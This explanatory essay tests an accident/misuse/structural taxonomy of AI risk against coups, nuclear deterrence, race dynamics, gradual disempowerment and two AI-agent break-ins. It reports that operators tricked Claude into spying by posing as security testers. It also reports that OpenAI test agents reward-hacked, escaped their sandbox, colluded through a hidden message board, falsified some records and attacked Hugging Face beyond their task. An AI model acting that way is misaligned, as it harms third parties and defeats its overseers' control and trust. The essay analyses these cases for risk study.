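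Caplan considered succession the key to a regime's longevity. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives, and a regime can't easily rule out a successor like that while freer countries exist to influence its future leaders. Clare (2024), in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, suggests that a regime could avoid this problem by putting its ideology and objectives into an AI system that outlives its leaders. AI might also help it win wars or outgrow its rivals. Clare still thinks that one totalitarian power is unlikely to dominate the world and that a regime lasting millennia is a low-probability risk.

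The surveillance part of this argument is much easier to believe than the part about succession. Software can already search recordings and match faces. A system that runs a state for centuries would have to keep its aims fixed through wars, repairs and upgrades, and nobody has shown how to build one.

*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that efforts to reduce other global risks, including through monitoring, may open new paths to totalitarianism. A system that watches everyone to catch terrorists would also give a dictator much of what they need.

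### Would anyone get away with it?

Forethought agrees that a small group would struggle to seize power if everyone had the same AI capabilities. It expects the number of leading projects to shrink, but recent experience is mixed. In one dataset, four groups worked on the models that cost most to train from 2000 to 2020, and more than twenty have done so since. The Chinese company DeepSeek has also come close to the leaders with relatively little computing power. Forethought considers this evidence weaker than its reasons to expect concentration, although a runaway lead is still a forecast.

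Competition among AI developers protects better against a company executive who tries to seize power than against a president who does. The executive starts without an army and would have to outwit both competitors and the state, but a president may already have lawful command of the armed forces, and competing AI systems do little to counter that.

Institutions may also resist. In October 1973, the US attorney general and his deputy left office rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The next official in line carried it out, but the public reaction did Nixon lasting damage. Forethought replies that a leader could replace such officials with AI systems that never resign, but this works only after they have been replaced. In Forethought's own scenario, a popular president has to push past hostile media, resignations and a court before he can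 install loyal AI across the executive branch. Any of these could stop him, so the argument supports acting early more than it supports the view that resistance is hopeless.

Sceptics can also say that a leader determined to take power would simply remove the safeguards. Forethought replies that a leader can't easily remove some of them alone, such as the terms of a contract between a government and an AI company. It also thinks many leaders would try to take power only if they had an easy opportunity. That seems right for a politician who drifts into abusing power, but it is less reassuring about someone who has planned a coup for years.

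Finally, the technology may not arrive. A robot army would need physical skill as well as intelligence, so cheap robots would not be enough. Forethought cites a rough estimate that running a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour and could eventually cost less than $1, but accepts that robots need significant further progress to match people at every physical task. It argues for preparing anyway because the capabilities could come quickly, while good rules take time to write and test. Preparing unnecessarily would sacrifice some productivity, since several of the safeguards slow research down.

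### What exists so far

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows some of what a person or group would need to seize or keep power with advanced AI, but it doesn't show anyone doing so. The clearest example for surveillance is Clearview, which now sells its face searches mainly to police and other state bodies. But a human officer still has to decide whether to arrest someone, and can refuse.

Control over advanced AI was already fairly concentrated in April 2025. Only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held the top score on a widely used test of difficult science questions, according to Forethought, and companies were using new models internally for months before releasing them. But employees could use versions with few restrictions, so no executive had the exclusive access that the scenario requires.

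Models have improved a good deal since then, but such a coup also depends on how institutions use them. No army has given autonomous machines enough of its fighting that one person could use them to seize a capital. Until one does, a plotter needs soldiers, or a secret factory that can build machines to replace them.

### When the dictator's AI stops obeying

Forethought's longest scenario is useful for testing the limits of the long-term misuse category. In it, the fictional Dr Nathan Reeves runs an American project to build superintelligence. He fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into a weapon, so he makes all future systems secretly loyal to himself. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state, promising "more rational governance".

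If the robots obey Reeves throughout, this is misuse, though it is less obviously malicious because he may believe he is preventing a war. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rob Bensinger called global totalitarianism a small but non-negligible risk if people learn to make AI do what they want. He worried more about developers who lack moral humility and damage humanity's future in less extreme ways. Reeves could fit either description, and the grid's broad definition of misuse covers both. Avin's "malicious use" applies only if good intentions don't exempt him.

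If the system helps Reeves take power and then ignores him, Bensinger's rule moves the case to the accident cell, because Reeves's plans no longer affect the outcome. Forethought considers such a coup possible if the system has hidden its real aims. Reeves would be less likely to use a system that was obviously disloyal. The rule describes the aftermath well, since people would face the same uncontrolled system whether its builder had wanted power or a cure for cancer.

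The sorting is less helpful for prevention. A comment on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* argues that a human coup attempt would probably make it very easy for a misaligned system to seize power, because the plotter has to trust the AI with that power and can't easily use other people to control it. Reeves's ambition therefore helps to cause the accident, and a rule against one person commanding so many robots might have prevented it. Someone who looked only in the accident cell could miss that rule, because it is a safeguard against misuse.

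David Krueger's objection to Bensinger also applies here. He asked whether "intend" means seeking an outcome or merely knowing it was likely, and wrote elsewhere in the thread that "a known side-effect is not an accident." If Reeves knew his system might turn on everyone and went ahead anyway, "reckless" describes him better than either column heading.

In a third version, the robots obey Reeves for ten years. Then, after many updates, they begin to put the survival of the regime above his orders, and he can't correct them. Bensinger's rule doesn't classify the whole period as either misuse or accident, because Reeves gets what he wants and later loses it. The rule works better when applied to each stage separately. The first ten years are misuse, and what follows is an accident that the misuse made possible.

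In a similar case without drift, Reeves dies and the system continues to enforce his ideology exactly as he instructed. By Bensinger's rule this is misuse, because his intention still shapes the outcome, even if everybody alive wants it to stop. The usual remedies are to deter the person misusing the system or take it away from him, and neither is possible once he is dead. As in the long-term accident cell, the people living under the system can't correct it or switch it off.

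The "race dynamics" that Avin listed in this cell could give someone like Reeves the chance to stage a coup. Two armies that fear each other might rush poorly tested robots into service, even though neither army wants a coup.

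## The same harm with and without intent: two computer break-ins by AI agents

Two recent computer break-ins are a good test of the grid's columns, because the harm was similar and the intent was not. In September 2025 hackers used AI agents to spy on companies and governments. In July 2026 AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to attack it. (An agent here is an AI model connected to software tools, which can carry out a long series of steps without waiting for a person.)

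### GTG-1002: people chose the targets

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, noticed suspicious activity on some of its customers' accounts. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November, attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

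People picked the targets. Claude then mapped each network, looked for weaknesses, wrote attack code, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by how useful it might be to a spy. It stopped for a person's approval at a few points, such as before breaking in and before taking data out. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the person for two to ten minutes.

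Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but that figure doesn't measure responsibility. Someone who chooses the victim and approves the break-in has made the decisions that matter for intent, even if those decisions take only ten minutes.

The operators lied to Claude, claiming to be security professionals testing defences. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, but the lie worked for long enough to get the campaign started. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

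Over ten days Anthropic banned the accounts it found, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers, the programs that flag suspicious use. Its report names no victims and is the company's own account of how criminals used its product, so outsiders have to take much of it on trust.

### Hugging Face: agents chose the target

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 the company announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, and said it didn't know who was responsible. It had already reported the intrusion to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days after the announcement, OpenAI said the agents were its own.

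OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) explains that the agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to obtain a hidden piece of text. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. The test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

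OpenAI also let in three outside investigators, two from METR (a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI) and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them discovered that they could leave each other messages in a shared software service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

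Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could do. In some ExploitGym programs, the flaw doesn't actually give an attacker a way in. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from that group. An unsolved task was therefore about

(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved.

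The agents on the board looked for a way to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. But they wrongly assumed that a grader would read the record of their work and reject those answers. METR thinks they went to Hugging Face mainly to find out how this grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such grader, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

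Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its internal systems and downloaded four private collections of code. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reported that, according to Hugging Face, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed connected with ExploitGym or a similar test. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace passwords and keys, but found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or datasets. On the way in, the agents had also taken over a workspace that another organisation was renting from a cloud company.

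Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, and METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July, after more agents had broken into parts of its own research systems and set off an alarm. OpenAI then disabled the test, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model.

### Two cells, two sets of remedies

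GTG-1002 belongs under near-term misuse. It also meets Avin's narrower standard of malicious use, although a government may consider spying on foreign companies legitimate intelligence work. The July attack is a near-term accident, because the agents did something their developer did not intend. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told The Record that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

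The columns are a good guide to what each company did next. Anthropic looked for hostile users, banned them and improved its methods for finding more. Those steps would not have helped in July, since only a few OpenAI employees could use the main model and none of them wanted to attack Hugging Face.

OpenAI instead changed how it trains, tests and contains its models. It found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original found a way to copy it. The agent was rewarded, which made it more likely to cheat again. Over the training runs that produced the main model, cheating and unauthorised probing of the surrounding computer systems both became more common. OpenAI now plans to penalise such behaviour across more of its training and to set thresholds for stopping a training run. It has also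 put its tests behind several independent barriers and expanded its use of monitors that read an agent's written reasoning and alert staff. OpenAI says its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach, which is plausible, but it designed them knowing what they needed to catch.

None of this would have done much to stop GTG-1002. Claude was working for paying customers over the ordinary internet, so there was no test environment to secure. But a model harder to fool might have refused, and better training could help with that.

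Some remedies work for both accidents and misuse. A classifier that detects dangerous actions can flag them whether or not a person intended them. OpenAI has classifiers to stop customers from using its products for hacking, but it had switched them off for the test. It reports that they would have flagged the agents' actions as unsafe.

Remedies that depend on intent can block defenders or let attackers through. When Hugging Face's staff asked commercial AI models to help analyse the attack, the models' safeguards could not distinguish them from attackers, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The company had to use a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. Claude made the opposite mistake with GTG-1002, accepting the attackers as defenders. Attack and defence look much alike within a conversation, so checking who the customer is may be more reliable than judging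 what they type. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted organisations access to its models for cyber defence.

Hugging Face also had to contain the attack before it knew whether it was an accident or misuse. It would have had to close the same security holes and replace the same passwords whether the agents were working for a spy agency or for nobody. Intent matters more to the organisation whose model did the damage, and to the courts.

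### The agents' own purpose

The grid classifies harms only by what people intended. That was enough for the Tempe crash, where the software had no plan involving Elaine Herzberg. But the agents in July had a plan. They chose a target, divided up the work, dropped methods that failed and kept going for days. One agent passed its notes to another that had the same task and more time, and this second agent then sent hundreds of assignments to the rest.

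Early reports played this down. A Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That claim holds up fairly well, since the agents seem to have wanted information rather than damage. The article also suggested that the AI did not know it was hacking. But METR read the agents' written reasoning a month later and found that they had recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and had joined anyway. At least one agent called the activity malicious and stayed out of it.

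METR also sorted the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in how the grader worked, 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts, 66 in getting passwords or other shared resources, and 21 in helping other agents. An agent could have several motives. These numbers are rough because an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the sorting and the investigators had no time to check it closely. About 5% of the agents under investigation also ran on this model, and METR noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about.

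Several agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results might help other agents cheat. An agent that cared only about its own score, or that had a strong drive to keep itself running, would not do this. A simpler explanation than a wish to help, which one researcher suggested to METR, is that OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate, so they treated requests on the board much like instructions. Testing this was outside the scope of the investigation.

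The agents seem to have had a purpose in a limited sense. Whether or not they experienced anything, they chose the attack as a means to an end and adjusted it as they went. OpenAI gave them that end, which was to pass the test. One leading agent pursued the possibility that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs in the test, and seems to have dropped it when others found no connection. So nothing here shows that the agents brought a lasting ambition of their own to the test.

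The most important difference between the two break-ins is that a person selected the victim in 2025, while in 2026 the agents did. Calling the 2026 break-in an accident conveys that no person chose Hugging Face, but not that the agents did. Partly for this reason, some later classifications treat misalignment as a separate category.

"Unintended" also needs qualifying, because OpenAI had asked its agents to break into software. It told them to use one specific flaw in each program and warned that any other approach would fail, but it did not intend their choice of target or their methods. The case also differs from the Tempe crash, where better software would probably have saved Herzberg. The July agents were good at what they had been trained to do, and more skill would have made the harm worse.

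### Unlucky, negligent or reckless?

OpenAI calls the attack an "outlier scenario" caused by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". It names three of these: the impossible tasks, the models' persistence and the messages between agents. It also admits that, with hindsight, some early signals described in its report could have triggered an earlier response.

| Date (2026) | What agents did | What OpenAI did |
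|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Got onto the internet without permission, partly with tips from an earlier message board; others used strangers' exposed passwords to create pages on Hugging Face | Around this time, an internal team noticed some of the messages and the forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the shared software service | Staff followed up an alert, traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test did not have to stop |
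| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Took it offline, revoked the agents' access, rebuilt it and reported the flaw to its maker |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and began a new message board | Restarted its hacking tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Had not yet noticed |
| 19–20 July | Broke into OpenAI's own research systems | Followed up an alert, stopped the test and contacted Hugging Face |

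Bad luck is the least convincing explanation. ExploitGym's creators had said that some of its tasks might be impossible. OpenAI had trained for persistence on purpose, and staff had seen agents exchanging messages weeks before. Rare behaviour is also to be expected when a company runs so many agents at once. Suppose each agent has only one chance in 10,000 of starting a message board. With 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one does so is

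1 − 0.9999²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%.

After that, the others only have to find it.

Some facts count in OpenAI's favour. It responded to the early July failure within about a day, and the agents got out again through a different, previously unknown flaw. A company can't measure a model's most dangerous abilities without letting it use them somewhere. OpenAI also describes the incident as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking anyone without authorisation, so its staff had no earlier case to learn from.

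OpenAI's critics say it had plenty of warning. Axios interpreted the technical report as showing that the company had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others (*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). In August a coalition of 15 states demanded answers. A press release from Pennsylvania's attorney general, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, says OpenAI had "released" an experimental model without adequate safeguards, which is wrong if it means a public release. A nonprofit then sued, arguing that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). OpenAI called that case meritless.

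California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack foreseeable because OpenAI had tested models it "knew to be dangerous in a flawed and exploitable testing environment", according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. The state also says that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and ignored obvious signs that its agents had escaped. It is asking a court to order changes and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each of two OpenAI entities. If each of the 80 or so incidents in the complaint counted as one violation by both entities, the penalties would total only about $400,000. A court could count violations differently, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more.

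No court has yet tested these claims. OpenAI replied that it had investigated openly, and that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI company has found. METR mentions reports of other companies' agents setting up improvised message boards, which gives some support to OpenAI's claim that the problem is widespread. But this argument could also hurt OpenAI's defence, because a problem that every major company has seen is harder to call unexpected.

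Negligence fits OpenAI's own account best. The company says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents either did not know about the message board or did not see its significance when they dealt with the failure in early July. Their staff had linked the board to ExploitGym on 27 June, so the leaders should have known.

Recklessness is harder to establish. The staff who let the test continue in June come closest, but they may have thought the worst outcome was a broken internal service. Whoever approved the restart on 7 July had less excuse, because by then OpenAI knew that agents had taken over that service. If that person also knew about the escapes to the internet in May, it would be reasonable to call them reckless. As with Uber's managers, the answer depends on who knew what, which the published accounts don't make clear.

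METR's investigation can't fill this gap. METR spent six days on OpenAI's premises, and the terms excluded the company's safeguards, its response and the origins of the behaviour in training. METR took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says the removals took out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR has argued that a full inquiry should also trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the planned fixes would work. The Decoder reports that this could take weeks or months, and inquiries in other fields can take longer (the NTSB spent 20 months on one car crash).

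### How much of the long-term risk has happened?

Avin's lecture listed attacks on computers under near-term malicious use, and GTG-1002 fits there. The July attack is harder to place because it fits both the near-term and long-term rows of the grid. The agents' basic fault was reward hacking, which researchers had studied as a near-term problem since at least 2016. But by collecting passwords and computing power, the agents also pursued the convergent instrumental goals that Avin put under long-term accidents.

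The row labels don't resolve this, since the agents fit both. They were near term because they existed in 2026, and long term because they were far more capable than anything that existed when Avin drew his slide in 2018.

Much of the long-term scenario has now happened on a small scale. Capable agents ignored their instructions, worked together, gained access to other people's systems and carried on even though they had reasoned that it was wrong. Agents also practised deception, and in about 7% of the records METR examined, they had falsified some of what they appeared to have done. These were small trials, and in every case where METR saw agents explain themselves, the agents were trying to fool the automatic grader rather than people.

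There has been no lasting loss of control, and the damage was limited and repairable. Hugging Face shut the agents out, and OpenAI later shut down the models. Some agents that lost their access waited for it to return. One of them had apparently mistaken the block for an overloaded service, so its waiting is weak evidence of how an agent would behave if it knew that someone was trying to stop it.

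California's complaint uses "loss of control" more loosely than Bostrom, whose argument concerns an agent that nobody can ever bring back under control. The complaint says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, of which the company had made 27 public. IBTimes UK points out that this does not mean 80 successful attacks. An agent that gets past its limits for an hour counts towards the 80. None of the incidents described in these accounts involved a permanent loss of control.

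Still, OpenAI deserves little credit for ending the July attack, because the victim and an unexplained shutdown stopped the agents six days before OpenAI noticed anything wrong. According to the complaint, an agent escaped again during a training run on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours, longer than it should have, before staff stepped in.

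## Harm that nobody intends and no malfunction causes: arms races and crises

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that AI can make the world more dangerous even when all systems work as designed and nobody misuses them. They recommend a "structural perspective", which means examining how technology changes people's incentives and surroundings, and how these in turn shape what people do with technology.

### When changing one actor changes little

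Their argument starts with the complaint that both labels draw attention to the last step before the harm. Someone who sees misuse will want to change the culprit's motives or take away the tool, and someone who sees an accident will want a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. Both assume that one person or organisation could have prevented the harm by acting differently.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe think that in many situations such a change would leave the risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche set off by a skier. If the slope is steep enough, something else will set it off even if that skier stays home, so it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep.

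Incentives can also contribute to a harm that looks like an ordinary accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of the pressures on Uber's engineers before the Tempe crash. This is a fairly mild criticism of the grid, because the crash still fits in one of its cells. Their two main examples are harder to place.

### Railway timetables in 1914

The first example is how Europe's armies planned to mobilise by rail before the First World War. The train schedules interlocked, so a government had to decide quickly and could not easily mobilise only part of its army. If it waited while a neighbour mobilised, it might face a whole army with half of its own ready. So even a government that only wanted to defend itself had a reason to mobilise early, and its neighbours could not easily tell whether it was preparing to attack.

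On this account, the railways helped cause the war even though they worked as intended and nobody misused them. A calmer government in one country could not have changed the other countries' railway timetables.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the case only as an illustration and note that scholars still debate how much the railways mattered. One well-known episode supports both sides. On 1 August 1914 the German emperor asked his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east against Russia instead of west against France. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise such a deployment. After the war, one of the army's railway experts argued that it could have been done. If he was right, the generals limited Germany's leaders more than the timetables did.

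### Finding an enemy's hidden weapons

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's second example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each country having a second-strike capability, meaning it can hit back after a nuclear attack. Countries protect this capability by hiding some of their weapons, for instance on submarines or on trucks that keep moving. As long as an attacker can't expect to destroy all of these weapons, it can expect to be destroyed in return if it strikes first.

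Suppose AI becomes much better at combining satellite pictures, sonar and intercepted signals, and one country uses it to track more of a rival's submarines and trucks. The rival can no longer be sure that its weapons would survive an attack. In a crisis, it has to consider using them before it loses them. The first country knows this, so it has a reason to strike before the rival does. Both may end up in a war that neither wanted, even if no AI is used in the fighting.

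The danger can build up well before a crisis. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), better tracking would push all nuclear powers towards hair-trigger alert and force them to take increasingly ambiguous signs of an attack seriously. A government with less time to decide and worse evidence is more likely to act on a false alarm.

In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, Rodriguez (2026) interviewed two specialists for 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy works at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Lalwani used to work on technology and national security at the White House. They think finding every hidden nuclear weapon will remain extremely hard, even with AI. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other. Trucks are easier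 to find, but a country can cover its roads with netting or build decoys. An attacker also couldn't fully rehearse a strike on these weapons, because the rehearsal would look like the beginning of a war.

An attacker needs near-perfect information because a single surviving submarine could destroy many cities. Suppose a country has 60 hidden submarines and trucks, and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all 60 with probability

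0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 5%.

If the chance is 99% for each, the figure is 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 55%. Only a reckless leader would attack at either odds. But the two odds look very different to the country with the hidden weapons, and it may not know which applies. Winter-Levy pointed out that rivals can see a new network of undersea sensors but may not notice better software for analysing data that a country already collects.

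AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* takes the danger of a successful first strike more seriously. Mobile launchers are easy to destroy once an attacker knows exactly where they are, and a country with working missile defences might not have to destroy every weapon in the first attack. But missile defences have a poor record. Winter-Levy said the United States was considering a system that could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years. It might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

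AI could also help the side that is hiding. Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues that AI may improve military deception so much that it acts as a "fog of war machine", as quoted in Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

The sceptics have the better case about whether a first strike would work. But the structural argument depends only on governments fearing one, and that fear can do damage even if no attack could succeed. Winter-Levy expects countries that worry about their weapons to build more warheads, drive their launchers faster and perhaps let lower-ranking officers order a launch. Each of these steps makes a successful first strike harder and an accident more likely.

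The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February 2026 meeting of more than 60 people from government, industry and research. Participants disagreed on whether AI would make nuclear weapons safer or more dangerous. Their most consistent worry was speed. One panellist argued that the slowness of human diplomacy can calm a crisis, and that faster systems could remove that delay.

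In a background paper for the meeting, Austin Long of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology notes that China and the United States have rejected letting AI alone decide on a nuclear launch. That rule guards against a malfunctioning machine starting a war, but it does little about the tracking problem, in which people make every decision, each for understandable reasons.

A war that began this way would not fit clearly into any cell of the grid. The tracking software would have worked as intended, and the leader who launched would have deliberately used a nuclear weapon, not an AI system. Someone could accuse the first country of misusing AI by threatening its rival's deterrent. But the United States has long aimed to limit the damage an enemy could do by targeting that enemy's nuclear forces, and its officials would call such tracking prudent.

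This case fits the avalanche comparison less well. One country acting alone can make some difference, because quieter submarines or better decoys reduce its own fear without threatening anyone. Restraint by the country doing the tracking is less effective, because the rival can't check that it has stopped analysing the pictures. Replacing the leading country with another wouldn't help, because, as the Institute for Law & AI points out, if very advanced AI does threaten deterrence, the danger exists whoever wins the race to build it.

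### A race between two developers

An invented game gives a cleaner example of a risk that one actor can't reduce alone. Two competing AI developers each choose to be careful or fast. A fast developer always beats a careful one, and two developers at the same speed have equal chances of winning. The winner gets a prize worth 100. A careful winner causes no harm, but a fast winner's system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, which cancels the prize and makes each developer lose 100.

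If both are careful, each can expect 0.5 × 100 = 50. If only one is fast, it can expect

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−100) = 60,

and the careful one can expect 0.2 × (−100) = −20. If both are fast, each can expect

0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × (−100) = 20.

| One developer's expected result | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 50 | −20 |
| It is fast | 60 | 20 |

Each developer does better by being fast, whatever the rival does, so two self-interested developers will both be fast. They each get 20, when they could have had 50 if both had been careful. If one of them then switches to being careful, the other wins, the switcher's payoff falls from 20 to −20, and the chance of disaster is still 20%.

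A modest fine may be enough to prevent a race but too small to stop one that has already started. Suppose a regulator fines any fast developer 15. Two careful developers will stay careful, because speeding up alone would bring 45 instead of 50. But two fast developers won't slow down, because slowing down alone would bring −20 instead of 5. They would have to slow down together, or the fine would have to exceed 40.

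If the chance of disaster rises to 30%, being fast against a careful rival brings only 40, so neither developer gains by breaking an agreement to be careful. But against a fast rival, being fast still brings 5 and being careful brings −30. The developers no longer need a fine, but each needs good evidence that the other is being careful. This is close to the nuclear case, where two countries may both prefer peace and still strike because each expects the other to.

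Real competition differs from the game in several ways. Companies can talk to each other, change their minds and learn from small failures. Nobody knows the true chance of disaster, and a company that thinks it is 2% will behave differently from one that thinks it is 30%. Careful work may also win customers, as it does for car makers whose buyers value safety, but this incentive is weaker when most of the damage would fall on people who aren't customers.

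Officials still make this argument. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who said the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from operating "at machine speed". He knew accidents were a risk but thought a rival's choice could force him to accept it.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that such risks often need collective remedies. Countries have to agree on the problem and on what limits to set, and then they need ways to monitor compliance and punish violations. Two of their precedents are the Montreal Protocol, which restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The treaty closely parallels the tracking problem because it limited defences that could have weakened the other side's ability to retaliate. Compliance with it was easier to check, though, because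 large radars are visible in satellite pictures, while improvements to the software that reads those pictures are not.

### Losing influence slowly

Structural harm can also be slow, unlike war and disaster, which are sudden. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power. Co-author David Krueger had criticized the division between accident and misuse in 2023.

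Their starting point is that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and for over a century about 60% of output has gone to pay for labour. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. People can influence these institutions openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, but even when they do neither, they have influence because the institutions need their work.

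If AI does people's work better and more cheaply, companies and governments need people less. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose business to one that doesn't. Workers lose their wages, and with them much of their influence over what companies produce. A government that gets most of its money from taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. Companies can use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which makes it harder to pass laws that would slow the process.

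In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay comfortable, perhaps on a government income, but have less and less say in a booming economy. In the more extreme one, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until some can't afford necessities. Neither outcome requires a system that disobeys its owner. Kulveit and colleagues stress that methods for making each system do what its designers want would not be enough, because the designers themselves are under pressure to replace people.

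The race game has the same difficulty on a small scale. A company that keeps its human managers may go bankrupt while the rest of the economy continues as before.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks a society is unlikely to slide into disaster without serious opposition. He argues that gradual scenarios like this one treat technology as the main force in history and people as passive. In his view, they include feedback that makes each problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as political movements, conflict over jobs and changes in public attitudes.

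Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipated Jedlička's objection. They expect attempts to resist, but think that pressure from one part of society will weaken resistance in another. For example, a parliament might want to pass a law protecting jobs, while companies that profit from replacing workers pay for campaigns against it. Whether resistance succeeds probably depends on timing. While people still do most of the work, they can strike, withhold taxes or refuse to serve, but they have much less to bargain with once they have been replaced. The objection is therefore strongest for the early years, when opposition would also be most useful.

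He still expects that the anticipation of very advanced AI could itself cause major social disruption, which he calls a "social singularity". That harm would also require no malfunction or misuse, so his criticism challenges the story in *Gradual Disempowerment* more than the idea of structural risk.

The forecast is speculative because nobody has seen an economy that does not need people, and because it is based on the assumption that AI will eventually be better than humans at almost every kind of work.

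### A third kind of harm, or a cause of the other two?

A defender of the grid could reply that structure is an earlier cause of accidents and misuse. Developers race, one of them releases a system too early, and the system malfunctions. The disaster in the invented game is an accident by the grid's definition, and the race explains why it happened. Similarly, cheap data collection may encourage a company to misuse people's photographs, but this is still misuse.

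Zwetsloot and Dafoe would agree with much of this. They offer the structural perspective as a complement to the other two and apply it to cases that already look like accidents or misuse. Later introductions, such as the 2022 Cambridge talk, instead listed structural risk as a third category beside accident and misuse.

The reply works less well for the nuclear crisis and for gradual disempowerment, where the last step involves neither a faulty system nor an obvious misuse of one. The defender could stretch "accident" to cover any harm that nobody intended. That would give gradual disempowerment a cell, but it would also lead people to the wrong remedies, such as making a system more robust, which does not help people who are disempowered because the system does their jobs reliably.

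Another objection, which Rohin Shah raised in the argument with Krueger over the word "accident", is a moral one, that talk of structure lets individuals off too lightly. The invented game supports part of this objection. When both developers are fast, each can truthfully say that stopping alone would not reduce the risk. But the first developer to go fast had no such excuse, because its choice raised the chance of disaster from zero to 20%, and the second chose to join a race that it knew was dangerous.

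Besides choosing its own speed, a developer caught in a race can offer to slow down if its rival does, let outsiders check its work, or support a law that binds both of them. A company that says competition leaves it no choice while lobbying against such a law deserves little sympathy. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland's comparison of technology to an open door, which people still have to decide to walk through. A developer that can't stop the race alone still shares responsibility with its rival for whether they try to stop it together.

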